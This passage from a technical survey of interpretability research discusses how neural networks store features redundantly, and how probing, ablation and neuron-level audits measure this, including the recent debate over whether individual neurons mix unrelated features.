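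A second experiment produced a more severe loss. Hermann and Lampinen gave a small network lists of 32 binary inputs. The first half of each list contained an easy cue that a weighted sum could detect, and the second half contained a hard cue that depended on a parity calculation, which no weighted sum can perform. The network relied more on the easy cue even when that cue matched the label only 80% of the time and the hard cue matched it 90% of the time.

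Probes could reliably read the hard cue from the last hidden layer only when the network was using it, and nonlinear probes did little better. But probes could still read individual inputs used to compute the hard cue with about 80% accuracy, even when their half of the list was useless for predicting the label. The researchers used only 512 examples for decoding and evaluation, so a nonlinear probe with more data might have recovered more.

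Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found that networks often still represent overshadowed features well. They took networks that relied on a misleading cue, such as the background in photographs of birds, and froze everything except the last layer, which turns features into class scores. They then trained a new last layer on a small set of examples where the cue no longer predicted the answer. The table gives the accuracy on the worst group, the combination of label and cue that the network classifies least accurately.

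| Task | Misleading cue | Original network | New last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird or landbird | Background | 74.9% | 92.9% |
| Whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another | Negation words | 65.9% | 74.7% |
| Whether a comment is toxic | Mentions of groups, such as a religion | 55.6% | 70.1% |

The two text tasks used BERT, an early language model. Since the new last layer only takes weighted sums of the frozen layers' outputs, the improvement must come from information already in those outputs. Retraining the last layer did not always recover everything. On the sentence task, it scored below the 77.7% reached by a method that trains the whole network with extra weight on the worst groups.

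These networks had all been pretrained on other data and may have learned the better features then. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained networks from scratch, on images with an easy digit in the top half and a harder picture in the bottom half. When the digit always matched the label during training, accuracy on the worst group was 0%. A linear probe could still identify the bottom picture with high accuracy if it was another digit or a piece of clothing, but not if it was a car or truck. When the digit didn't match the label in just 1% of the training examples, the probe did well on cars and trucks too.

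Kirichenko and colleagues accept Hermann and Lampinen's finding that networks can fail to represent a useful feature, but argue that this does not happen in many practical tasks. The difference in difficulty between the cues seems to matter a great deal. A few counterexamples got the network to learn about cars and trucks, but in the parity task the network still relied on the easy cue even though it was wrong on a fifth of the examples.

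These experiments predate current language models, but Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) tested more recent ones on mathematics, instruction following and questions about documents in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*. They varied how strongly a misleading shortcut was linked to the right answer in the training data, and a stronger link often made the models perform worse. Because they measured the models' answers and not their activations, a drop in performance could mean either that a model no longer computed the better feature or that it gave the feature too little weight. The second is possible in a language model, since the Qwen model that answered YES to every logic problem still represented which arguments were valid.

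## Testing for copies of a feature by removing and sampling neurons

A network may keep a feature in a single neuron or across thousands. Researchers have two main ways to find out which. In subset probing, they train a probe on some of a layer's neurons and compare its score with that of a probe on the whole layer, which shows whether those neurons carry enough information to detect the feature. In subset ablation, they remove some neurons from the model and measure how much its predictions change, which shows whether the model can make similar predictions without them.

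### Why a few neurons can nearly match a whole layer

Suppose 100 neurons each respond weakly to French. Each neuron's activation varies from text to text with a standard deviation of 1, and French raises its average by 0.5. If a decoder adds up n of these neurons, French raises the sum by 0.5n. When the neurons vary independently, the standard deviation of the sum is only √n, so French shifts the sum by 0.5√n standard deviations. For normally distributed noise,

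AUROC = Φ(shift/√2)

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations. One neuron gives 0.64, ten give 0.87, and all 100 give nearly 1.

In a real layer, neurons often vary together, for example because the topic of a text affects many of them at once. If every pair of neurons has a noise correlation of ρ, the shift becomes

0.5√n / √(1 + (n − 1)ρ).

| Neurons read | AUROC, independent noise | AUROC, correlation of 0.1 |
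|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| 100 | nearly 1 | 0.86 |

With correlated noise, ten neurons do almost as well as the whole layer, even though each is a poor detector by itself. Adding more neurons does not average out the noise they share, so even an unlimited number would only reach 0.87, the same as ten neurons with independent noise.

A small sample of neurons can also match the whole layer when no two neurons are alike. Suppose a layer holds five features and each of its 100 neurons responds to a different mixture of them. Almost any five neurons then give five equations with five unknowns, so without noise a linear decoder can recover all the features exactly. Success on a small sample here shows that the layer's activity has fewer dimensions than the layer has neurons, not that the neurons are copies.

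The effect of an ablation also depends on how the rest of the model uses the neurons. Suppose the noise is independent across neurons, and a later layer adds up all 100 neurons and classifies a text as French if the sum is above 25. The sum averages 50 for French texts and 0 for others, so the layer detects 99.4% of French texts. Zeroing one neuron lowers this only to 99.3%. Zeroing 50 neurons lowers the average sum for French texts to 25, so the layer misses half of them. Yet a new probe on the 50 remaining neurons would have an AUROC of 0.99. If half of all texts are French and we set the 50 neurons to their average value instead of zero, the layer still detects 96% of French texts. Most of the damage from zeroing therefore comes from a threshold that no longer fits rather than from lost information.

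### Probing the most useful neurons

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* used k-sparse probes, which are linear probes that can use at most k neurons. The researchers trained them on the MLP neurons of seven open language models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They tested more than 100 features, including programming languages, parts of speech and facts about people, and lowered k from 256 to 1. If a feature has its own neuron, its probe should still do well at k = 1.

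Neurons chosen as the best in a large layer can score highly by luck. With 100 positive and 100 negative examples, the best of 14,000 neurons unrelated to a feature would typically reach an AUROC of about 0.66 on those examples, which is higher than the 0.64 of the neuron that does respond to French in the example above. The researchers avoided this problem by scoring their probes on inputs they had not used to choose the neurons.

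Researchers found individual neurons that responded almost only to French, to code in the Go programming language, or to US patent documents. Probes for other features needed several neurons. This may be because the neurons hold the feature in superposition, or because the feature is a combination of simpler ones. For instance, a probe for living female soccer players could do poorly with one neuron and well with three if the model has separate neurons for being alive, being female and playing soccer.

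Sparse probes are not good at counting copies of a feature. Once a probe uses one copy, a second adds little to its score, so the probe may leave it out. The researchers note that finding all the relevant neurons would require repeatedly removing the ones already selected and probing again.

Setting the French neuron to zero raised the prediction loss on French text by 8% on average in the smallest model, but by only 0.2% in the largest. The largest model has about 524,000 MLP neurons and the smallest about 12,000, so the largest may have more neurons that detect French. The smaller effect could also mean that its French neuron matters less or that later components compensate for its loss.

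In an earlier study, *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models*, Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues (2020) suggested that most neurons in a language model are redundant. They examined two early language models, BERT and XLNet, and counted 9,984 neurons in each. These neurons were coordinates of the residual stream, taken from each layer's output vector, not MLP neurons. They grouped coordinates whose values rose and fell together over about 44,000 tokens, kept one random member of each group, and trained classifiers on the ones they kept. They could discard 85% of the coordinates in BERT and 92% in XLNet without lowering the average accuracy across 11 language tasks.

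These percentages do not mean that the discarded coordinates were copies. The grouping could put coordinates with a correlation of about 0.3 in the same group, and at that correlation one explains only about 9% of the variation in the other. The classifiers also only had to do well on the chosen tasks, so a discarded coordinate could have held information that those tasks didn't require.

Dalvi and colleagues then looked for the smallest set of coordinates that kept at least 97% of the full accuracy on each task. In BERT, that set had 290 coordinates for identifying parts of speech but only 10 for judging whether two questions mean the same thing. But they had first trained the model further on the question task, which may have concentrated the relevant information in a few coordinates. *Few Dimensions are Enough* (2025) also reports that BERT can perform well with very few dimensions, but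 it too involved further training, so its result does not show that the information was there before that training.

### Probing random neurons

If a feature is spread widely over a layer, a random subset of the layer's neurons should be enough to detect it. Nanda, Speicher and colleagues tested this on 30 image models in *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations* (2023). They trained a linear probe for a new task on random neurons from the last layer before the output, and repeated this with five random selections. For ResNet50, a standard image classifier, a probe on 20% of the neurons came within 5% of the whole layer's accuracy at sorting pictures into ten kinds of animals and vehicles. Different random selections gave similar results.

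They also measured how many neurons a probe needed to keep 90% of the whole layer's accuracy. Converting their percentages into numbers of neurons gives roughly the following:

| Model | Neurons in the layer | Needed for 10 kinds of animals and vehicles | Needed for 102 kinds of flowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT S-16 | 384 | 115 | 190 |
| ResNet18 | 512 | 100 | 255 |
| ResNet50 | 2,048 | 205 | 1,640 |
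| WideResNet50-2 | 2,048 | 100 | 1,025 |
| VGG16 | 4,096 | 205 | 820 |

For animals and vehicles, 100 to 205 neurons were enough whether the layer had 384 neurons or 4,096. Much of the apparent redundancy in the wide layers may therefore come from the task being easy. The flower task needed many more neurons, and in ResNet50 it needed 80% of the layer.

Nanda and colleagues compared random neurons with principal components, the directions along which a layer's activations vary most. When k was more than about 20% of the layer's neurons, k random neurons did about as well as the top k components. The researchers did not conclude that single neurons were copies of one another. The result fits the example of the five features, in which the neurons are different mixtures of a smaller number of underlying quantities. The researchers also found that when a smaller sample lowered accuracy, most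 of the loss fell on a few classes, so a good average score can hide the loss of particular features.

Researchers have found similar effects in text encoders, language models that turn a passage into a single vector for tasks such as search. Takeshita et al. (2025), in *Randomly Removing 50% of Dimensions in Text Embeddings has Minimal Impact*, tested six encoders on 26 tasks. Removing a random half of the vector's coordinates lowered performance on search and classification by less than 10%.

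Redundancy varies between encoders and tasks. In *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings*, Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2025) kept only the first few coordinates of each vector. On classification, two encoders lost little accuracy with just eight coordinates, or 0.2% of the original. Another encoder, E5-large, lost about 13 points with 128 coordinates, or 12.5%. Search performance fell more than classification performance, plausibly because search depends on finer distinctions between texts.

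In *Neuron Empirical Gradient*, Zhao, Jiang and Yoshinaga (2024) tested the MLP neurons of a larger language model, Llama2-7B. For each of six tasks, they ranked all 352,256 neurons by how reliably each one indicated the right answer. They then split the ranked neurons into groups of 64 and took a vote within each group. Accuracy declined only gradually from the best groups to the worst, and even the worst did better than guessing.

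This is weaker evidence for copies than it may seem, because the votes came from gradients rather than from the neurons' activations. A gradient estimates how much a small change in a neuron would change the probability of each answer. It depends on what the rest of the model computes, so a neuron's vote could be correct even if its activation contained no information about the answer. The result shows that many neurons can influence the answers consistently, but not that each one stores the relevant feature.

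### Removing every combination of a small group

Removing neurons one at a time can miss a feature that several neurons carry, since the others may be enough to preserve it. The most thorough test is to remove every possible subset of neurons, but this is only practical for small groups because the number of subsets grows from 2⁶ = 64 for six neurons to about 10³⁰ for 100.

Shilov and colleagues tested all 64 combinations of the six neurons that favor words starting with a vowel after "an". They used 100 prompts on which the whole group had passed their tests. They removed all other MLP neurons in the group's six layers, except the four that are active on nearly everything, so that none of the removed neurons could take over.

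They measured the damage by the KL divergence,

KL = Σ p log(p/q)

where p is the original probability of each possible next token and q is its probability after the ablation. It is zero if nothing changes. If the model was originally certain of a token, a KL divergence of 0.7 means that the token's probability has fallen to about 50%, and 4.56 means that it has fallen to about 1%.

| Members of the group kept | Average KL divergence |
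|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| All except those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| All except those in layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
| Only the one in layer 14 | 0.68 |
| Only those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| Only those in layers 5 and 12 | about 0.2 |
| None | 4.56 |

The neuron in layer 14 alone produces most of the group's effect, yet removing it from the full group changes almost nothing. The neurons in layers 5 and 12 can largely replace it. But the six neurons are not interchangeable, because those two together perform better than the four that remain after the neurons in layers 5 and 14 are removed. Shilov and colleagues therefore describe the neurons' contributions as unequal and partly substitutable.

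Part of this tolerance may come from the way a model turns scores into probabilities. Suppose a model is choosing between two words, and each of six neurons adds 1 to the right word's score. With all six neurons, the right word leads by 6 and has a probability of 99.8%. With five, it leads by 5 and has a probability of 99.3%. With none, the two words are tied at 50%. Removing one neuron takes away a sixth of the lead but barely changes the probability. Measuring the scores directly would show each neuron's share.

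Other groups are much less robust. Shilov and colleagues also tested seven neurons, in layers 23 to 27, that help the model repeat a name from earlier in the text. Removing a single neuron in layer 23 raised the KL divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. If the model had been certain of the right token, a divergence that large would mean the token's probability fell below 0.1%. The effect may be so large because the other neurons depend on the output of this one, which is in the group's earliest layer, but the experiment did not test this.

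### Removing a direction instead of a neuron

Removing a feature's direction avoids having to find every neuron that carries it. If u is a vector of length 1 along the feature's direction and h is the vector of activations, the ablated activations are

h − (u · h)u.

In the example with 100 neurons, French adds 0.5 to each one, so u has 0.1 in every position. Subtracting the component along u removes the entire French signal, while zeroing one neuron removes only a hundredth of it. Removing a random direction also takes away about a hundredth on average, because its squared overlap with u averages 1/100.

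This explains why the function-word feature in *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* looked useless when the study removed a single unit, but not when it removed the feature's direction. Removing that direction did 148 times as much damage as removing a random direction. For a second feature, which marks sentence boundaries, the ratio was 228.

These ratios show that the directions matter far more than random ones. They don't show how many units carry each feature, because removing a direction would erase the feature whether those units were copies of each other or parts of one distributed code. Removing a direction also damages any other feature that overlaps with it. Removing the function-word direction did only 1.6 times as much damage at function words as elsewhere, so the damage was not confined to function words.

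We also can't assume that standard models spread their features in the same way, because this model was unusual. It had 125 million parameters, and each MLP block combined 2,304 ordinary units with 768 logic units. Each pair of logic units computed two values, A and B, between 0 and 1. One unit output A × B ("A and B"), and the other output A × (1 − B) ("A but not B").

The study also removed whole blocks of logic units. Removing them from each layer separately raised the loss by amounts that add up to about 3.5 nats, while removing them from all 12 layers at once raised it by 5.16 nats. The larger joint increase suggests that the layers partly compensate for one another. The first layer was an exception, since removing its logic units alone raised the loss by 2.23 nats.

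### What makes networks redundant

Experiments on the causes of redundancy have mostly used image classifiers and small networks, so it is unclear how well their results apply to language models. The best-supported cause is spare width, meaning that a layer has more neurons than the task needs. Nanda and colleagues trained versions of ResNet50 with narrower last layers and found that redundancy gradually disappeared as the layer shrank. When the layer had only eight neurons, a probe needed about 90% of them to come close to the accuracy it reached with all of them.

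*An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) reports a related result for image classifiers. The researchers kept a random sample of neurons in a wide last layer and set the rest to zero, without retraining. Once the sample was large enough, the classifier performed about as well as one trained from the start with a last layer of that size. Unlike the French detector, which uses a fixed threshold, these classifiers choose the class with the highest score. Removing random neurons probably shrinks all the scores by similar amounts, which leaves their order mostly intact.

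Noise favors using a network's extra width for copies of a feature, because averaging several copies makes the feature easier to detect. Nanda and colleagues found more redundancy in models trained on images that had been altered slightly to fool the models. This is consistent with noise causing redundancy, but such training also changes a network in many other ways.

Dropout, a training method that switches off random neurons at each step, should have a similar effect. *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory* (Marshall and Kirchner, 2024) treats dropout as a noisy channel. If each layer loses a fraction D of its neurons, a code without redundancy keeps only (1 − D)^N of its information after N layers, while a suitable redundant code can keep about 1 − D. With 10% dropout and 12 layers, the code without redundancy keeps 28% and the redundant code can keep about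 90%.

Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether dropout increases redundancy. *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks* (2022) reports that dropout significantly increased redundancy in the hidden layers of small networks that computed logic functions. But when Nanda and colleagues trained versions of ResNet50 with dropout rates from 0.1 to 0.8, the rate made almost no difference to redundancy. This may be because the last layer of ResNet50 is so wide that its features are already redundant without dropout.

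A network with few neurons may have to give up some features to make others more robust. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) describes networks with 16 to 128 hidden neurons that learned several parity tasks at once. Dropout reduced their effective number of features by up to half, and the narrow networks lost more than the wide ones. The paper's proposed explanation is that the networks spread important features over more neurons and dropped less essential features to make room.

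## The dispute over whether neurons mix unrelated features

We can know how many neurons carry a feature without knowing how many features each of those neurons carries. If a neuron mixes unrelated features, its activation is a poor guide to any one of them, and removing the neuron damages them all. The standard account is that such mixing is common and that superposition explains it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a recent survey, still gives this account. In October 2026, researchers at the AI company Goodfire began to argue that the account is mostly wrong.

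### The case for mixed neurons

The best-known mixed neuron is in InceptionV1, an early image classifier, and responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, Korean text and the requests that browsers send to websites. When a human rater scored that model's neurons for interpretability, the median score was 0 out of 14, meaning that the rater could not form any hypothesis about the neuron. OpenAI researchers automated this kind of rating the same year and found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by their most generous measure.

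In 2019, Chris Olah and Nick Cammarata found a circuit in InceptionV1 that seemed to show how neurons mix unrelated features. A car feature appeared to spread into a set of neurons for dogs. As Cammarata recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), they thought the network was storing the car across those neurons so that later neurons could recover it. This could work in principle. If a car raises many dog neurons slightly and a dog raises a few of them strongly, the pattern across the neurons distinguishes the two, even though no single neuron does.

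But neurons can be mixed without superposition, as in the rotated code for French and questions. Bricken and colleagues trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, and the neurons still weren't cleanly interpretable. They explain this using an example with one neuron, which either fires or doesn't, and four features, A to D, exactly one of which is present at a time. Each feature predicts a different next token. If the four are equally common and the neuron fires only for A, the model can predict the token with certainty when A is present but otherwise has to split its probability among three tokens, so its average loss is ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, which lowers the loss to ln 2 ≈ 0.69, so training favors the mixed neuron.

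A decoder that reads only this neuron can't tell A from B. If we add a second neuron that fires for A and C, each of the four features produces its own pattern, and a decoder that reads both neurons can identify all four features even though both neurons are mixed. So even if the older account is right about individual neurons, it doesn't follow that features are hard to recover from the whole layer.

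### Related offshoots instead of unrelated features

Cammarata, who now works at Goodfire, has changed his mind about the car circuit. He reports that no later neuron reads the combination of dog neurons that supposedly stored the car feature, and that to his knowledge nobody has published a second circuit of this kind. A probe might still detect cars from the dog neurons, since the car feature changes their activations, but the network doesn't seem to use them to detect cars.

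He also blames the design of InceptionV1 for its unreadable last layer. In a model with the same size and training data but later improvements to the architecture, he finds 99–100% of the last-layer neurons easy to interpret. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that neurons are a poor basis for explaining AlexNet, another early image classifier, because its representations are distributed. That result could reflect how image classifiers work in general or, as with InceptionV1, the limits of an old design.

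Cammarata trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes. In the small ones, a single neuron covered many kinds of car, and in the larger ones it split into neurons for specific kinds. This differs from packing unrelated features together, and the difference affects what can be recovered. When cats and cars share a neuron, other neurons or the rarity of the two features can often show which is present. If a small network has only a general car feature, it may never have represented the difference between two models of car, in which case there is nothing to recover. The toy networks of Elhage and colleagues also merged features in this way when the features always occurred together.

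Cammarata says that neurons usually seem to mix unrelated features because of how they grew during training. One neuron he describes first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think its triggers had nothing in common. The cat-and-car neuron may have a simpler explanation. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape that cat faces and cars share.

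For language models, Cammarata's main evidence is a preliminary audit of the open model Qwen3-32B. In most recent models, a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers computed from the residual stream. It can be positive or negative, so the neuron can either add its output vector to the stream or subtract it. Cammarata calls the two signs the neuron's poles and counts them separately. He estimates that about 90% of poles do mainly one job, though many of these also respond to a few closely related things. Roughly 7% combine two related jobs, and he cannot yet explain the remaining 2–4%.

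The figure of 90% depends on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation must be for the audit to exclude it. A neuron for the Titanic, for example, also activates weakly on other voyages and steam engines. Some of that neuron's activations looked unrelated because it was detecting that the next word would be "boat", and the tool considered only the preceding text. Cammarata treats the percentage as a rough indication.

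The 90% is also hard to compare with the low scores from 2023, because the models, tools and definition of success have all changed. Chris Potts of Stanford University described the essay as little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Hilton could be right even if neurons are readable, because someone who can describe most neurons individually may still not know how thousands of them work together.

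### How many neurons a model uses at once

The companion paper *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a model depends on its weaker activations. The researchers used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its MLP blocks contains many small networks, called experts, and a router chooses a few for each token. Together, the chosen experts have 4,096 neurons per layer. On every token, the researchers kept the 320 most strongly activated neurons in each layer and set the other 92.2% to zero. The loss rose by only 2.9%.

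Tigges and colleagues had AI agents write a short description of what each neuron does. Given a description, another model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Replacing a neuron's strong activations with ones simulated from its description undid part of the damage from ablating it, reaching 73% of the most that such a repair could achieve. They found that most neurons have either a single role or one role that matters far more than the rest, though they accept that some have mixed roles.

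Weak activations can contain information even if removing them raises the loss only slightly. In the earlier example, the activations of 100 neurons each rise by 0.5 for French text, with random variation of standard deviation 1. If the experimenter zeroes every activation smaller than 3 in size, fewer than one of the 100 remains on average, even on French text. The loss won't change if later layers don't use the French signal from these neurons, but a probe on the original activations of all 100 would detect French almost perfectly.

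Average loss can also hide damage to rare features. Suppose a model's loss is 2 nats per token, and zeroing the weak activations destroys a feature that matters on one token in a thousand. If the loss on each of those tokens rises by 5 nats, the average rises by only 0.005 nats, or 0.25%. About eleven such features could be destroyed without raising the average by more than the 2.9% that Tigges and colleagues measured.

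There is also older evidence that weaker activations matter. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng found that a neuron's very highest activations account for only a small part of its effect, and that the inputs behind lower activations are often quite different from those behind the highest. Tigges and colleagues, by contrast, report that most of a neuron's influence comes from roughly the top and bottom 3% of its activations. The two findings may be compatible, because 3% at each end is a much wider range than the handful of top examples researchers often use to describe a neuron. In addition, Oikarinen and Weng studied image models, whose neurons may behave differently from those in language models.

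### The replication on 23 models

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reversed the test to see whether the sparsity result holds more widely. The study allowed the loss to rise by 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model had to keep on each token. It covered 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. Seventeen were dense models, which run all their MLP neurons on every token, and six were mixture-of-experts models.

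In all four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, Google's family of open models, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed for each token still rose about twentyfold.

| Dense family | Range of sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
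| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The falling share supports the view that each neuron in a large model has a more specialized role. But the rising count means that a researcher who wants to find everything that carries a feature on a particular token has far more neurons to search. The counts do not show how many of the 286,000 neurons are copies, or how many features they represent together.

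The result of Tigges and colleagues also looks less sparse after we count the whole MLP block. Besides the experts that the router chooses, their model has a shared expert that runs on every token, and they left it untouched. A shared expert with 512 neurons per layer fits the reported figures. With those neurons included, their method keeps

(320 + 512) / (4,096 + 512) ≈ 18%

of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. However, this overstates how many the model needs, because the method keeps every neuron in the shared expert, however weak its activation. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed 12% of them to stay within the same loss. This is still a smaller share than any Gemma 3 model needs.

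Mixture-of-experts models may be unusually easy to interpret. *The Expert Strikes Back* compared them with dense models using k-sparse probes and found that neurons in experts consistently mix features less, especially when the router uses a smaller share of the experts. This could be because an expert's neurons only process the tokens that the router sends them. For example, a neuron might respond to the word "bank" in texts about both money and rivers, but if the router sends its expert only the financial texts, the neuron will seem to have a single meaning.

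The replication found some support for this explanation. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the tokens into groups with k-means, a standard clustering method, instead of using the router. The neurons looked almost as selective within these groups as on the tokens the router had chosen. inneratom-ai did not run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity.

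The choice of text could matter as well. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that the Goodfire results need testing on unusual inputs such as gibberish, attempts to bypass a model's safety training, and patterns the model must learn from the prompt. A neuron with one role on ordinary text could have another on such inputs. Tigges and colleagues describe a neuron for Colorado that also has a rare role involving tornadoes, which a smaller sample of text could easily have missed.

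### Judging neurons by what they add

Most descriptions of neurons are based on the inputs that activate them. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked instead at what each neuron adds to the residual stream. They did this work in a research program run by the AI company Anthropic. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

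One of their examples shows why the two approaches can disagree. A neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the word "John" both in questions about a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and in questions about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks mixed because these inputs have little in common, but its output is the same in both cases and makes sense. An existing automated description of the inputs that activate the neuron did not mention "John".

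Shone and Dunlap's result therefore does not rule out neurons that respond to unrelated inputs. A decoder that reads only the "John" neuron could determine that the model is likely to output "John", but not whether the text is about passwords or the Bible. That information would have to come from other neurons or from elsewhere in the residual stream.

They also found that they usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong, though those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. If each neuron were an essential step in a single chain, changing any one of them would have been enough. The result fits a model that recalls a fact through several routes, which can partly compensate for one another.

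A readable neuron can therefore be just one of many that carry the same information. The six neurons that Shilov and colleagues found for words after "an" are another example, since each has a clear role but removing any one of them does almost no harm. If zeroing a neuron for a fact changes nothing, the neuron's description may still be correct. A wrong answer after zeroing many neurons doesn't prove that the fact is gone, because the model may still represent it, but too weakly to affect the answer. Shone and Dunlap report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) that most of the unlearning methods they tested seem to hide knowledge rather than remove it.

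Other work finds that neurons are useful to study but rarely act alone. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons describe a model's computations about as sparsely as sparse autoencoder features do. About 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model's verbs agreed with their subjects, but other neurons may carry the same information. *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features* (2025) split activations into small groups of neurons that are active together and found that related features reuse some of the same combinations. Each neuron in such a group might have a sensible description even though the feature depends on the group.

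### Packing in the residual stream but not in the neurons

The Goodfire and Anthropic results concern individual neurons, so they do not show whether features share directions in the residual stream. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that features do share directions there, but that this superposition does not extend to the MLP neurons. The claim applies only to well-trained models near full capacity, because a model with spare capacity does not have to compress its features anywhere.

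Linsefors first argues that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. A neuron that detects a single feature can filter out small errors in what it reads from the stream, because its nonlinear function reduces weak inputs to almost nothing. If many features shared each neuron, the next layer would have to combine several neurons to read any one of them, and each would bring errors from the other features it carried. A network could use some of its neurons to correct these errors, but Linsefors thinks the benefit probably wouldn't justify using neurons this way.

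The need for compression is also much greater in the residual stream than within an MLP block, because every layer writes to the stream and each block has several times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. The largest Gemma 3 model has 1.3 million MLP neurons but only 5,376 dimensions in its stream. Even the 286,000 neurons it needs on a typical token amount to about 53 per dimension, so their output vectors cannot all be at right angles. This does not prove that the stream holds more features than dimensions, since many neurons may write the same feature.

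Linsefors's remaining evidence comes from VPD, a Goodfire method that splits a model's weights into simpler components. It found fewer active components in the MLP blocks than there were neurons, but with superposition there should be more components than neurons. However, this count could be too low, because VPD might miss components that matter on very few inputs or merge several into one.

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) do not accept the distinction. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, they start from the view that each neuron contributes to several features and that the context determines which ones. But they agree with Linsefors about the stream. They argue that even with a perfect list of features, the model would still have to write and read them through a space with too few dimensions, which creates spurious connections between unrelated features.

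If Linsefors is right, how easily a feature can be recovered depends on where we look for it. Within an MLP block, a probe on the neurons that compute the feature could read it with little interference. In the residual stream, the feature would overlap with others, so removing its direction would also damage them. Removing the neurons would be more precise, but would leave whatever other layers had already written to the stream about the feature.

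## Recovery by other components after an ablation

Removing the components that write a feature changes the residual stream that later components read, and those later components can respond in a way that keeps the model's answer almost the same. The best-studied case involves attention heads, the parts of a transformer that copy information from selected earlier positions into the stream at the current position.

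GPT-2 small, an early language model with 144 attention heads, can complete "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced this ability to a group of heads that work together. In the last step, heads called name movers copy the name that appears only once to the output. Researchers measure success by the margin, which is the score of the right name minus that of the other name.

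Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, found an average margin of 2.57, which makes the right name about 13 times as likely as the other. The three main name movers directly contribute 2.52 to the margin, but setting all three to zero lowered it by only 0.28. Other heads had changed what they added:

| Heads | Contribution in the intact model | After removing the name movers | Change |
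|---|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 2.52 | 0 | −2.5 |
| Eight backup name movers | 0.57 | 1.68 | +1.1 |
| The other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 | +1.2 |

Wang and colleagues had found that the eight backup heads take on the name movers' role when the name movers are removed. Removing only the backups lowered the margin by 0.30. Removing all eleven heads lowered it by 1.30, almost twice the sum of the effects of removing each head separately (0.67).

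However, the backups supplied only about half of the compensation. The rest came from heads whose combined effect had been to lower the margin. These include the negative name movers, which Wang and colleagues found to work against the correct name.

### A second copy, a second computation or less opposition

An answer can survive an ablation for several reasons, which have different implications for where the feature is:

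| What preserves the answer | The other component before the ablation | The other component after it |
|---|---|---|
| A second copy of the feature | Already writes the feature | Writes the same as before |
| A second computation of the feature | Adds little or nothing | Works out the answer and adds more |
| Less opposition | Lowers the answer's score | Lowers it less |

A feature that has a second copy stays in the residual stream after the ablation, but one that a later component must recompute from information the ablation left intact, such as the names in the prompt, may be missing for several layers. A probe placed between the ablated component and the backup could then fail even though the model still answers correctly.

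A score can also recover because a later component opposes it less, but this kind of recovery cannot supply an answer. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, describe an early component that adds an amount x to a score and a later one that responds by subtracting 0.7x. Removing the early component also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3x and the component looks less important than its direct contribution suggests. But if no other component supports the answer, no support for it remains after the removal.

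*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) uses the equation y = x + f to distinguish a later component that cancels the first from one that replaces it. Here x is the first component's contribution, f is the later component's response and y is the result. In the intact model, x equals the correct value, u, and ablation sets x to 0. If f always equals −x, then y is 0 both before and after the ablation. If f is 0 while x is present and u once it is gone, then y is u in both cases. An experimenter who measures only the change in y sees no effect in either system, although only the second gives the correct value.

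### From backup heads to the Hydra effect

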